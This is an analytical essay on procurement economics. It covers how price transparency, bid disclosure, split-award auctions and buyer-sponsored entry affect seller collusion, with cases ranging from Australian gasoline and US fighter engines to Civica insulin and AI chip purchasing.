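Australia's five largest gasoline retailers used to send their prices to a company called Informed Sources every 15 or 30 minutes. Each retailer could see the others' prices, but drivers couldn't. The country's competition regulator sued in 2014, alleging that the service helped the retailers coordinate. Under the settlement, Coles left the service in April 2016, and Informed Sources agreed to offer its data to others, such as app developers.

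The settlement seems to have backfired. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that margins in Melbourne rose by 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at the other four retailers, or by roughly half. Drivers had hardly any more apps than before. Informed Sources sent people to check most of Coles's stations every day, so the other four could still track Coles's prices, but Coles could no longer track theirs as closely.

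Byrne and colleagues argue that Coles's slower reactions committed it to its prices for a while. Its rivals could undercut Coles slightly and still charge more than before. Coles lost a third of its market share, but its daily profits rose by 4 percent because its margins were higher. Its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77 percent. Brown and MacKay predicted a similar effect for online sellers whose pricing algorithms update at different speeds.

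Two of the researchers had worked for the regulator on the case and another for 7-Eleven, one of the five retailers. They found that cutting off one retailer was worse for drivers than letting all five share prices, but their results don't show what would have happened if nobody had shared prices.

### Who uses the information?

| Case | Who learned more | Age of the data | Did buyers use it? | Result |
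| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish concrete | Sellers and buyers | About three months | Unknown | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean gasoline | Sellers and buyers | Up to 15 minutes | A lot in some areas, little in others | Margins up 9% on average |
| German gasoline | Mainly buyers | Real time | Yes, through apps and radio | Prices down 2.7% |
| Israeli supermarkets | Sellers and buyers | Continuously updated | Mainly through the media and advertising | Prices down 4–5% |
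| Australian gasoline | Nobody; Coles lost access | 15–30 minutes | Almost no new access | Margins up by about half |

The best explanation for these differences is that publication gave more useful information to buyers in some markets and to sellers in others. German sellers already knew each other's prices, so publication mainly helped drivers. In Chile, the results depended on how much drivers searched. Israeli shoppers didn't need to search because discount chains had a reason to tell them about prices.

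In Denmark, the delay in publishing prices probably hurt buyers more than sellers. A builder in April can't buy concrete at January's discount, and another customer's discount may be a poor guide to what the builder could get. But a seller can still learn in April which rival was undercutting it in January. Publication also revealed discounts that had been secret, whereas gas stations and supermarkets already displayed their prices to anyone who visited.

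Every case involved prices for individual sellers, so the comparison can't show whether publishing only averages would have been safer. The number of sellers may also matter. The later version of the German study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026), found that disclosure helps competition more where there are many sellers.

### The dilemma in public tenders

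Governments open bids in public partly to prevent corruption. An official who opens them alone could tell a favored firm its rivals' bids, let it change its own bid, or invent a reason to reject a cheaper offer. If everyone can see the bids, losing firms can complain and outsiders can look for suspicious patterns.

Stigler called publicly opened sealed bids "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". He expected collusion to work best against buyers that report their prices fully and honestly. A city that publishes the bids for every school and bridge gives contractors a complete record of who has undercut whom, whereas a private company that builds a single factory can tell a contractor's rivals very little about the price.

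Stigler did not think that all government suppliers collude, partly because many governments buy too little of a product to make collusion worth the trouble. He predicted that prices would be higher and more uniform when buyers used public bids than when they negotiated privately, and he suggested testing this with records from lawsuits against American electrical equipment makers.

How much a ring learns from published bids depends on how the ring operates. If it has reserved a contract for one member and another member wins, the winner's name alone exposes the cheat. A city can't hide that name for long once the winner's crews start work on a public street. Publishing the losing bids then mainly helps the ring confirm that its other members bid as high as they had promised.

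Tacit colluders can learn more from published losing bids than members of an organized ring can, because they have not agreed on a winner and do not meet to discuss bids. A supplier that bids the reserve price to signal its willingness to collude also needs its rivals to see that bid. Keeping losing bids secret should therefore hinder tacit collusion more than it hinders an organized ring, whose members can show each other their bids.

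The experiments with concrete, gasoline and groceries did not compare disclosure rules for tenders. The Danish concrete market is probably the closest comparison, because it had a few regular suppliers and the price varied from order to order. The Danish evidence is a reason for caution about publishing every bid, but it does not show how much corruption secrecy might allow.

### Can a buyer publish less?

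**Delaying publication** is the easiest compromise, but Denmark's three-month delay did not prevent prices from rising. If colluding sellers can detect cheating only through publication, a delay has the same effect as holding tenders further apart. It would have to last years to stop patient sellers from colluding, and by then the prices may be useless to buyers.

**Aggregation** means publishing an average without saying who charged what. It doesn't hide prices when there are two equal suppliers, because one that charges $24 and sees an average of $22 knows that the other charged $20. With ten suppliers, one can't tell from the average which rival cut its price, but it may not need to. If all ten had agreed on $24 and one secretly charged $20, the average would fall to $23.60, and the others could start a price war without identifying the cheat. Averages are safer when they also change for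 reasons other than cheating, such as changes in order size or delivery distance.

Some regulators publish **only the lowest prices**, so that sellers have to price low to get listed. Martin (2024), in *Market transparency and consumer search*, estimated a model of the German gasoline market in which drivers did best when the website listed only the cheapest 20 percent of prices, spending 1.5 percent less than when it listed every price. Austria lists only the cheaper half of its stations, according to Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*. The increase that Bernhardt and colleagues found there suggests that such a rule doesn't guarantee lower prices.

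Finally, a buyer can give the full record **only to auditors**, who can check for corruption and screen the losing bids for collusion without showing them to suppliers. This compromise fits the theory best, but the price-disclosure experiments did not test it. It also depends on the auditors being honest and diligent. Suppliers may still get price information elsewhere, as Australia's gasoline retailers did when Informed Sources sent people to read Coles's prices.

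A government with a few regular suppliers and trustworthy auditors could reasonably open the bids in front of an auditor, publish the winner and the contract price, and keep the losing bids for investigators. Where officials are more likely to cheat than suppliers, publishing everything is probably safer.

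## Does buying from two suppliers protect competition or divide the market?

Auction rules do little to help a buyer with only one supplier. In the early 1980s, the US Air Force bought the engines for its F-15 and F-16 fighters from a single company, Pratt & Whitney, which critics blamed for rising costs and slow responses to complaints. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop a rival engine, held a competition, and split the order in February 1984. For fiscal year 1985, General Electric would supply engines for the F-16 and Pratt & Whitney for the F-15. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that giving the whole order to either company would have cost less than splitting it.

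The Air Force thought the split was worth the extra money. It expected having two suppliers to save it money in later competitions, make the suppliers more responsive to its needs, provide more capacity in wartime and protect it if one of them had to stop production. Civilian buyers split purchases for similar reasons. *Dual Sourcing with Price Discovery* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2016) gives the example of Texas, which bought influenza vaccine from both Novartis and Sanofi Pasteur.

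*Split-Award Auctions* (Chaturvedi, Katok and Beil, 2019) reports that many companies limit how much their purchasing managers can buy from one supplier. These limits keep the company from depending too much on one supplier and give losing bidders a reason to bid again. One buyer of printed labels for canned food always used three printers. It gave each at least about 20 percent of the work, to cover the cost of changing labels, and often split an order 50–25–25 or 50–30–20.

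Kokott, Bichler and Paulsen's *First-Price Split-Award Auctions in Procurement Markets with Economies of Scale* examines a year of purchases, each worth €250,000 to €175 million, by a large European electronics manufacturer. About a third of the company's first-price auctions were split awards, usually with two shares. In 81 percent of these, the company had committed in advance to using more than one supplier. In the other 19 percent, the bids determined whether one supplier would win the whole contract.

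### What a guaranteed share does to the bids

Suppose two suppliers, each with a cost of $17 a ton, bid for an order with a reserve price of $25. If the lower bidder gets the whole order, competition brings the price down to $17. If the buyer promises 70 percent to the lower bidder and 30 percent to the other, each supplier can bid $25 and be sure of selling 30 percent of the order at a profit of $8 a ton. Neither will accept less profit than that, so the buyer pays at least $21.80 a ton on average. With an equal split, the buyer has already divided the market between the suppliers, so both bid $25 without needing to collude.

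A third supplier restores some competition. *Auctions for Split-Award Contracts* (Perry and Sákovics, 2004) studies a buyer that offers a large contract and then a small one, and doesn't let the same supplier win both. If the three suppliers from the earlier example, with costs of $17, $19 and $22 a ton, bid for the whole order in a second-price auction, the $17 supplier would win at $19. The buyer could instead split the order and make the small contract 20 percent of it.

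With two contracts, the $17 supplier wins the large one and can't bid for the small one. The $19 supplier wins the small contract at $22 and makes $3 a ton. Knowing this beforehand, it won't bid as low as its cost for the large contract, because winning that would mean giving up the profit on the small one. Spread over the large contract, that profit comes to $0.75 a ton, so the $19 supplier bids $19.75, and the $17 supplier wins at that price. The buyer pays an average of $20.20 a ton.

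The small contract thus raises the price of both. In general, the buyer pays

**second-lowest cost + 2 × (share of the small contract) × (third-lowest cost − second-lowest cost).**

Splitting an order also makes collusion easier if the number of suppliers stays the same. In the basic model with three equal suppliers, a supplier that undercuts the others wins only the large contract instead of the whole order. If a is the large contract's share of the order, the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion falls from 2/3 to 1 − 1/(3a).

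| Split | Price with costs of $17, $19 and $22 | Threshold for collusion with three equal suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100–0 | $19.00 | 0.67 |
| 80–20 | $20.20 | 0.58 |
| 70–30 | $20.80 | 0.52 |
| 50–50 | $22.00 | 0.33 |

### When a second contract pays for itself

So a split has to change who bids. Perry and Sákovics consider suppliers that must spend money to work out their costs before they can bid. Suppose this costs $10, and each supplier's cost of filling the order is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. If three suppliers competed for the whole order, each would expect to make only $8.33 before subtracting the $10, so only two take part, and the average price is $66.67.

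If the buyer reserves 20 percent of the order for a second supplier, three bidders can each expect to make $10. The third supplier then bids, and the average price falls to $60. But if the third supplier would have bid anyway, the buyer pays $60 instead of $50 with no added benefit.

In this model, an equal split is never the best choice. Adding a second contract to raise the number of bidders from two to three saves money only if that contract is less than a third of the order. The limit is a quarter for going from three bidders to four, and a fifth for going from four to five.

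Under the collusion formula, keeping a third supplier with an 80–20 split raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.58, making collusion harder to sustain, but keeping it with an equal split lowers the threshold to 0.33. The threshold stays at 0.5 when the second contract is a third of the order. A buyer that wants to protect competition should therefore offer the second supplier the smallest share that will keep it bidding.

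This advice assumes that the buyer knows how small that share can be. Suppliers have an obvious reason to exaggerate what they need.

### What happened in the laboratory

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested guaranteed splits on 560 people, mostly master's students. Groups of four bid to supply about 100 units, and each bidder's cost per unit was a random number between 0 and 100. With sealed bids, the buyer paid an average of 32.89 per unit when the lowest bidder won everything. It paid 42.79 with an 80–15–5 split, 50.87 with a 50–50 split and 82.26 with a 34–34–17–17 split.

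All these prices were lower than the theory predicted, because people bid aggressively. But the theory predicted the extra cost of splitting fairly accurately. An equal split between two winners raised the price by 55 percent, compared with a predicted 52 percent.

The buyer also paid much less with sealed bids than in an open auction. With a 40–35–25 split, it paid 62.83 with sealed bids and 76.52 in the open auction, although the theory predicted no difference. The experiment regrouped bidders after every auction, so they had little chance to develop an understanding with one another. The advantage of sealed bids here is therefore in addition to any effect they have on collusion.

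Wider splits cost more with one exception, which Chaturvedi and colleagues found in a market where suppliers tended to have either very low or very high costs. When three of the four bidders each won a third of the order, a low-cost supplier only had to avoid coming last, so it could bid high. Giving the two lowest bidders a third each and the other two a sixth each made low-cost suppliers compete for the larger shares, and the average price fell from 93.95 to 91.31. This is useful to a buyer that has already decided to give no supplier more than a third. That limit was very expensive in this market, where the average price was 15.05 if one supplier won the whole order.

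### How two suppliers can hold out for a split

A buyer may prefer to make no promises and invite bids for half the order and for all of it, then choose whichever combination is cheapest. This gives two suppliers another way to keep prices up, even though it seems safer for the buyer.

Suppose each of two suppliers can make the whole order for $100 or half of it for $45, perhaps because the whole order would require overtime. If the buyer accepts only bids for the whole order, competition brings the price down to $100. If it also accepts bids for half, the suppliers can fill the order together at a total cost of $90, so the buyer might hope to pay less than $100.

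Instead, each supplier can ask $55 for half the order and $110 for all of it. The buyer then pays $110 for two halves, and each supplier makes a $10 profit. Neither gains by undercutting the other, because it would have to charge less than $110 to win the whole order and would then make less than $10.

If each supplier charges p for its half, it earns p − 45. Undercutting for the whole order would earn it at most 2p − 100. Sharing is at least as profitable if

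p − 45 ≥ 2p − 100, or **p ≤ 55.**

If half the order costs only $40 to make, the limit rises to $60 and the buyer may pay $120. The more money the split saves, the more the suppliers can charge. If half the order costs exactly half as much as the whole, the limit is $50 and the suppliers gain nothing from splitting.

Anton and Yao worked out this result in 1989 for suppliers that know each other's costs, as Perry and Sákovics explain. The arrangement needs no threat of a future price war, so it can work in a single tender between suppliers that never expect to compete again. However, both suppliers must expect roughly the same price for half the contract.

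Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in split award auctions*, found a similar pattern when suppliers don't know each other's costs. The buyer needs both halves, so either supplier can veto a split by asking a very high price for its half. The suppliers therefore have to settle on a price that both will accept, and that price doesn't vary with their private costs.

With three suppliers, no single one has a veto. If two of them ask $55 for half the order, the third can bid $54. If all three have the same costs and compete, the price of each half should fall to about $45, so the buyer pays about $90. Letting suppliers bid for half the order is risky with two suppliers but much more attractive with three.

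Even with two suppliers, the buyer doesn't always lose by accepting bids for half the order. *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) gives an example, restated here in dollars, in which making the whole order costs each supplier between $100 and $200. Making half the order costs $20 less than half that amount. The buyer pays an average of $167 if it accepts only bids for the whole order. If it also accepts bids for half, it pays between $158 and $179, depending on the price the suppliers settle on for half.

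The buyer can rule out the more expensive outcomes by refusing to pay more than $80 for half the order. An ordinary reserve price might leave the buyer with nothing, but this one wouldn't, because the buyer could still get the whole order from one supplier.

### Three years of missile bids

Anton and colleagues also obtained every bid that two defense companies made over three years to supply a missile to the US Defense Department. Each company named a price for the whole order and for various shares of it. The amounts below are in millions of 2005 dollars, multiplied by a constant to keep the real prices confidential.

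| Year | Cheapest bid for everything | Price of the split the buyer chose | Extra cost | Range of prices for all possible splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 404 | 500 | 24% | 500–556 |
| 2 | 480 | 548 | 14% | 537–548 |
| 3 | 382 | 428 | 12% | 428–430 |

In the first year, the company that had developed the missile won 86 percent of the order. The buyer paid the second company 144 for the remaining 14 percent, three times the extra 48 that the developer would have charged. The bidders could see from this that the buyer would pay a lot to keep both of them.

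By the third year, the total price was almost the same however the buyer split the order, but any split cost at least 12 percent more than buying everything from the cheaper company. Officials had complained that the companies were gaming them. Anton and colleagues think the bids fit a strategy of "bidding to lose", in which each company asks a high price for the whole order to steer the buyer towards a split. They draw only limited conclusions because the evidence comes from one missile.

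The second company may still have been worth keeping. Its bid for the whole order fell from 524 in the first year to 382 in the third, below the original developer's bid, even though the order was about a third larger by then. The price the buyer paid per missile fell by roughly a third. Some of this drop probably came from production experience, and nobody knows what the developer would have charged without a rival. The bids suggest that splitting the order kept a serious rival in business, but also that both companies learned to charge the buyer for the split.

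### Letting the bids set the shares

A guaranteed 30 percent is a poor incentive because the second supplier gets it at almost any price. Alcalde and Dahm propose a rule that makes each supplier's share depend on how far it bids below a price ceiling. If the lower bid is p₁, the higher bid is p₂ and the ceiling is b, the higher bidder's share is

**(b − p₂) / [2(b − p₁)].**

With a ceiling of $22 and bids of $18 and $20, the higher bidder gets 25 percent of the order. If it cuts its bid to $19, it gets 37.5 percent.

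The buyer uses the lowest losing bid as the ceiling, so it doesn't have to guess a good one. In the example with costs of $17, $19 and $22, the ceiling would be $22, and the two cheapest suppliers would bid about $20.06 and $20.50. They would get 61 and 39 percent of the order, and the buyer would pay $20.23 a ton on average. If the buyer fixed the same shares in advance, it would pay $21.32.

This is still more than the $19 it would pay a single supplier. Alcalde and Dahm show their rule can cost less than buying from a single supplier, but only if the third supplier's cost is close enough to the second's. They also assume the suppliers compete. If the third supplier belonged to a ring, it could bid high to raise the ceiling for the others.

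Kokott and colleagues tested simpler auctions, in which 285 students bid in groups of three. Half the order always cost a supplier more than half as much as the whole, so splitting it was wasteful. In one format, bidders submitted sealed bids for half and for the whole at the same time. In the other, the buyer auctioned the two halves one after the other. When half the order cost 52 percent as much as the whole, the cheapest supplier won everything in 87.5 percent of the sealed-bid auctions and about 71 percent of the sequential ones. The buyer also paid less in the sealed-bid auctions.

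Sealed bids for both quantities also worked well when splitting the order saved money, so they suit a buyer that doesn't know whether splitting is cheaper. The electronics manufacturer used this kind of bidding in only 5 percent of its split awards. However, the results came from groups of three, so the danger of using the format with two suppliers remains.

### How many lots?

Public buyers often divide a tender into lots, such as separate districts or types of work, and let firms bid for any of them. The OECD advises against offering as many lots as there are likely bidders. If three firms expect three similar lots, each can take one and bid high on the others. They don't need to discuss who deserves more or pay anyone for losing, and they may be able to do this without talking.

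If three firms collude over two lots, one of them wins nothing, so the others must pay it or promise it a later contract. Colluding firms face a similar problem when the lots differ greatly in size.

The OECD makes an exception where one firm might otherwise win everything. A city with one large contractor and two small ones may then do better with three lots, so that the small firms have work and can bid again next time. As with a split award, the city should expect to pay more in return for keeping those bidders.

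### Did the second engine save money?

The Air Force didn't decide in advance how to divide its purchases between the two companies. According to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, the Air Force's 1983 request for proposals said it would consider the effects of "dual awards", so both companies knew a split was possible. Their offers were about equally good if the Air Force chose a single supplier, but General Electric's was better for a split, mainly because of its warranty.

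The companies then competed every year for a share of the engines. For fiscal year 1990, Pratt & Whitney won orders for 138 engines and General Electric for 93, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*. Among the more powerful engines, Pratt & Whitney won 68 for $146.4 million, or about $2.15 million each, and General Electric won 54 for $126.8 million, or about $2.35 million each. The cheaper supplier of these engines therefore got the larger order.

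GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports that over the first four years of competition, the Air Force saved nearly 30 percent on buying engines, about 16 percent on operating and supporting them, and about 21 percent overall, compared with the program's baseline estimate. That estimate may have been too high. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* rates the new engines from both companies as twice as reliable and easy to maintain as the old one. These improvements could have reduced support costs even with one supplier, although Pratt & Whitney might not have improved its engine as much without a rival.

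Critics at the time were less concerned about money than about pilots' safety. Drewes (1987), in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, describes a minority who thought the competition had put pilots at risk.

The dispute over savings resumed with the F-35 fighter. Pratt & Whitney was building its engine, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing an alternative. GAO estimated in 2007 that keeping both would cost an extra $3.6 billion if production were split 70–30 and $4.5 billion if it were split equally. An equal split would cost more because unit costs fall as a supplier builds more engines, and neither supplier would build as many as the larger one would in a 70–30 split. Competition would have to save 10.3 percent in the first case and 12.3 percent in the second to recover the extra cost. GAO thought savings of that size were reasonable to expect, largely because of the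 earlier engine competition.

The Defense Department disagreed. In 2010 it projected that the second engine would cost another $2.9 billion through 2016 and decided that competition was unlikely to save enough to justify the expense, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011). General Electric and Rolls-Royce gave up on their engine in December 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, so nobody found out whether competition would have saved enough.

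GAO's case relied heavily on one success, the Air Force's engine competition. In the mid-1980s the Navy also brought in a second supplier for the engine of its F/A-18 fighter, but Pratt & Whitney had to build that engine to General Electric's design. Officials told GAO that this made the supplier somewhat more responsive but gave the companies no reason to compete on design. The Air Force had two different engines and an annual contest in which each company could lose a large part of its business. A buyer has much less bargaining power when the second supplier makes the same product and is assured a share of the orders.

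## Can a buyer discipline sellers by backing an entrant or producing for itself?

The US Air Force paid General Electric to develop a fighter engine, which gave it a second supplier. A buyer may also get a lower price merely because its suppliers know that it could back an entrant or make the product itself. *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination in Intermediate Good Markets* (Katz 1987) models a single manufacturer whose customers differ in how easily they could start making the product themselves.

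Suppose a buyer can spend a fixed amount F each year on its own pipe foundry, or on sponsoring someone else's, and then get pipe for v dollars a ton. If it needs q tons a year, this costs v + F/q per ton. It won't pay its present suppliers more than that, so

**highest price the buyer will pay = v + F/q.**

The threat of self-supply sets a lower price limit for a large buyer because the buyer can spread the fixed cost F over more tons. Suppose F is $30,000 a year, the variable cost v is $17 a ton, and the suppliers, whose costs are also $17 a ton, want to charge $24. A city that needs 10,000 tons a year could supply itself for $20 a ton, so the suppliers can charge it no more than $20. A town that needs 2,000 tons would have to spend $32 a ton to supply itself, so it pays $24. The threat lowers the price only for buyers that need more than about 4,300 tons a year.

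The city never builds the foundry, because the suppliers would rather make $3 a ton than lose the order. Its threat is credible because building would save it money if the price rose above $20. If the suppliers are colluding, the threat lowers their price but, like a reserve price in the basic model, doesn't make their collusion harder to sustain.

The threat is useless if the buyer can already get a lower price by ordinary bargaining. A city that could negotiate a price of $19 gains nothing from being able to make pipe for $20. O'Brien (2002), in *The Welfare Effects of Third Degree Price Discrimination In Intermediate Good Markets*, builds this point into Katz's model. Smith and Thanassoulis mention a more basic objection, that bringing in a new producer may cost too much for even the largest buyers. If F were $100,000, the city's limit would be $27 and it would pay $24 like everyone else.

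Inderst and Wey (2010) argue in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency* that this kind of threat can encourage suppliers to invest, although competition authorities worry that powerful buyers discourage investment. If the foundry option fixes the city's price at $20, a supplier that cuts its costs by a dollar a ton keeps the whole dollar, rather than the 50 cents it would keep if the two sides split the gains from trade equally.

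### When building takes years

While the buyer builds its plant, it still needs its old suppliers, and they have no reason to keep their prices down for a customer that is leaving. Scheffman and Spiller (1987), in *Buyers and Entry Barriers*, work out how much this weakens the threat. A buyer that starts building pays the monopoly price m for T years and then its own full cost c, including the cost of the plant. The highest price p that it would accept forever instead is

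**p = (1 − δᵀ)m + δᵀc,**

where δ is the buyer's discount factor for one year. With m at $24, c at $20 and interest at 10 percent, the city's limit is $20.69 if building takes two years and $21.52 if it takes five. Even a five-year delay leaves the city with more than half of the $4 saving.

This result is more hopeful than the usual theory of entry because a buyer that sponsors an entrant gets the low prices if a price war follows. An independent entrant cares about the price after it enters, and incumbents that have already paid for their plants can sustain a price war, so a high price today may attract nobody. Scheffman and Spiller add that a supplier has more to lose from a customer leaving if it can't recover the cost of its plant, so a buyer with enough bargaining power can push the price lower still.

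The result depends on the buyer's ability to make a visible, irreversible commitment, such as a signed construction contract. Otherwise the suppliers could offer a discount when the buyer starts talking to builders and withdraw it when the talks end.

### Who pays for the entrant?

Suppose ten towns each need 2,000 tons a year, and a new foundry would bring the price down from $24 to $17 a ton for all of them. Together they would save $140,000 a year for an outlay of $30,000. But each town saves only $14,000, so none will pay for the foundry alone, and each would rather let the others pay.

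In Scheffman and Spiller's model, having more buyers raises the price that a seller can charge without prompting one of them to build capacity. This effect disappears if the buyers can sign long-term contracts that take effect only if everyone signs.

A large buyer's threat may not help small buyers. Suppliers that can charge different prices will charge the city $20 and keep charging a town $24. If they had to charge both the same price, they would choose $20, because earning $3 a ton on 12,000 tons is worth more than earning $7 a ton on the town's 2,000. The city's threat would then protect the town as well.

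That is an argument for laws against price discrimination, such as the US Robinson-Patman Act of 1936. According to O'Brien, Katz found that banning discrimination raises total output if no buyer produces for itself with or without the ban. But O'Brien shows that the ban often raises prices if the large buyer's discount comes from ordinary bargaining, because a seller that must give every customer the same concession resists harder. Critics also point out that such laws prevent the selective discounts that can break up a cartel.

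A buyer can sponsor an entrant by guaranteeing to buy a certain volume, which may be enough for the entrant to borrow the rest of the money it needs. Fumagalli and Motta (2006) point out in *Buyers' miscoordination, entry, and downstream competition* that new cable television networks, for example, typically get commitments from cable operators before spending heavily on their launch. If lenders still refuse, the buyer can pay for its orders in advance, though it may lose the money if the entrant fails.

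Taking shares in the entrant eases the free-rider problem, since the sponsor gets part of what the entrant earns from buyers that didn't contribute. But it also gives the sponsor a reason to want those buyers to pay high prices. Sharing a design lowers F directly, but the two suppliers then have no reason to compete on design, as with the Navy's fighter engine.

### Why scattered buyers may not support a better supplier

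Even an entrant that needs no sponsor can fail if its customers don't trust each other to switch. Suppose a newcomer can make pipe for $13 a ton, has the same $30,000 of annual fixed costs, and offers to sell at $17. It earns $8,000 a year from each town it serves, so it needs four of the ten towns to cover its fixed costs.

A town will switch to the newcomer if it expects the others to, but not if it expects them to stay, because one order won't get the foundry built. A town that ordered alone would have to go back to the old suppliers, perhaps on worse terms. So all ten towns may go on paying $24 although they would all prefer to switch, and the old suppliers don't have to do anything to keep the newcomer out. Fumagalli and Motta show that a single buyer would avoid this problem and that the problem becomes less likely as the number of buyers falls. The newcomer could also make ordering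 early less risky by offering to pay a penalty if it fails to deliver.

Fumagalli and Motta argue that fierce competition among the buyers also helps. A manufacturer that alone gets a cheaper input can take customers from its rivals, and its order may then grow large enough to support the entrant. But *A Comment on 'Buyers' Miscoordination, Entry and Downstream Competition'* (Sevuk, 2025) shows that competing buyers may favor the incumbent because this raises their rivals' costs. Towns don't compete with each other, so neither argument applies to them.

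Incumbent suppliers can make the trap more reliable with exclusive contracts, in which buyers promise not to use anyone else. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley analyzed this strategy in 1991, and Segal and Whinston extended the analysis in 2000. In the example, the newcomer needs four towns, so the incumbents can keep it out by signing up seven. If each town expects the others to sign, each will sign for almost nothing, since refusing alone won't bring the newcomer in.

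Even if the towns are less pessimistic, the old suppliers can afford to pay them to sign. The suppliers make $140,000 a year from the ten towns. If they fully compensate seven towns for the $14,000 a year each would have saved, they spend $98,000 and keep the $42,000 that comes from the three towns that didn't sign. A cartel would find this harder than a single incumbent would, because its members would also have to agree on who pays the towns.

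*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2007) tested these exclusive contracts in the laboratory. Letting buyers talk to each other made the contracts less effective and forced the seller to offer better terms. But when buyers could talk and the seller could offer them different terms, sellers more often tried to divide the buyers by favoring some of them, and exclusion became more common. Secret offers weakened the seller. A follow-up experiment, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), found that communication between the entrant and the buyers helped the buyers coordinate on entry.

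According to Fumagalli and Motta, most countries bar a dominant firm from using exclusive contracts unless the contracts cover only a small proportion of buyers. This removes part of the danger, but it doesn't help buyers that stay with the incumbent only because they expect everyone else to.

### Hospitals that started a drug company

American hospital systems and philanthropies founded Civica, a nonprofit drug company, in 2018, after years of shortages and price increases for old generic drugs. Hospitals commit in advance to buying part of what they need, which gives Civica and its manufacturing partners a predictable volume. Its membership grew to more than 50 hospital systems, with about a third of the country's hospital beds. Because Civica is a nonprofit, its founders can't profit from charging later members more.

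Insulin was the clearest test of Civica as a threat to established sellers. Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi supplied nearly all the insulin sold in the United States. In March 2022 Civica announced that it would sell insulin for no more than $30 a vial. A year later, before Civica had sold any, the three companies announced that they would cut the list prices of some of their main insulins by up to 70, 75 and 78 percent, respectively.

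Civica's plan to sell insulin seems to have helped push the existing insulin makers to cut their list prices before it had sold any, but it probably deserves only a little of the credit. A change in Medicaid rebates, due in January 2024, would have made keeping list prices high very expensive for these companies, and they were also under heavy political pressure. Civica's first insulin went on sale in January 2026, at $55 for five pens.

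### Large buyers of AI chips

Designing an advanced AI chip costs far more than building a foundry for water pipe, but the largest buyers can spread that cost over a huge number of chips. A $1 billion design would add $100,000 to the cost of each chip for a company that needs 10,000, but only $2,000 for one that needs 500,000. Nvidia, the dominant seller, kept about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after production costs in the year to January 2025, so its customers had a lot to gain from an alternative.

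Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, in its data centers since 2015. Amazon also designed its own chips, called Trainium, and by October 2025 had installed nearly 500,000 of them for the AI company Anthropic. That month Anthropic also agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. In-house production by one large buyer had thus given another buyer an alternative to Nvidia, although Anthropic now depended on Google, whose AI models compete with its own.

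In October 2025 OpenAI backed an outside supplier by agreeing to buy six gigawatts' worth of AI chips over several years from AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing. The shares become available in stages as OpenAI's purchases grow and AMD's share price rises. This reverses the usual form of sponsorship, since the entrant paid the buyer for its commitment. The shares also let OpenAI gain when other companies buy AMD's chips, so it is less of a problem that those companies benefit from OpenAI's order.

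In Katz's model, a seller that can set a separate price for each customer will normally lower a buyer's price enough to keep it from producing for itself. Google and Amazon built their own chips anyway. Nvidia may have refused to lower its prices that far, but the two companies also wanted chips suited to their own work and a supply they could control. Nvidia's prices to its largest customers are confidential, so it is hard to tell how much these alternatives have saved buyers. The chip deals also involve one dominant seller rather than a group of colluding ones, so they are weak evidence on whether backing an entrant can break up a cartel.

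### Buying a supplier can help the others collude

A buyer that doesn't want to wait for a new plant could buy one of its existing suppliers. This protects the buyer, but it doesn't add a seller to the market and can make collusion easier.

Nocke and White (2007), in *Do Vertical Mergers Facilitate Upstream Collusion?*, identify two opposing effects of a merger between a seller and a buyer. The other sellers gain less by cheating on the collusion, because undercutting can no longer win them the merged buyer's business (the outlets effect). But the merged firm is more tempted to cheat, because its buyer division would still earn money during a price war (the punishment effect). The outlets effect is stronger when no other seller has merged with a buyer.

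*Vertical Merger, Collusion, and Disruptive Buyers* (Nocke and White, 2010) extends the model to buyers of different sizes. Suppose two sellers with no production costs supply two retailers, and consumers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. The sellers do best if the retailers sell 50 units at $50 each. One retailer can handle up to 40 units and the other up to 20.

| Which retailer merges with a seller | Share of the collusive profit that the other seller can win by undercutting | Merged retailer's profit per period in a price war | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion |
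| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 100% | – | 0.50 |
| The smaller one | 60% | $800 | 0.47 |
| The larger one | 20% | $1,600 | 0.36 |

The larger retailer would earn twice as much in a price war as the smaller one, so merging with it makes cheating more attractive to the merged firm. But the merger also leaves the other seller with only a third as much to win by cheating, and this effect outweighs the first.

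The 1984 US merger guidelines similarly warned that sellers may break a collusive agreement to win a particularly important customer, and that a merger between this "disruptive buyer" and one of the sellers could remove the temptation. The European Union's 2008 guidelines say much the same. Nocke and White's results support the concern about large buyers, although their model relies on the total business a cheating seller can win rather than on one especially attractive customer.

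### How merger authorities treat the threat of entry

Companies that want to merge with a competitor often argue that their customers could bring in a new supplier if prices rose. Scheffman and Spiller thought American merger policy gave this too little weight. The test in the 1982 guidelines seemed to be whether entry would defeat a price increase within two years. In their model, a seller facing a buyer that could build its own plant in two years is more likely to lower its price at once than to charge the full monopoly price until the plant opens. With interest at 10 percent, a merger that would otherwise raise prices by 5 percent would raise them by less than 0.9 percent.

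That calculation assumes a buyer large enough to carry out its threat, or several buyers that can sign contracts together. In *Are Judges Smarter Than Economists?*, Kleit and Coate (1991) report that several American courts accepted that the threat of entry could prevent price increases. They developed a model, based partly on buyers' strategies, to explain how it might.

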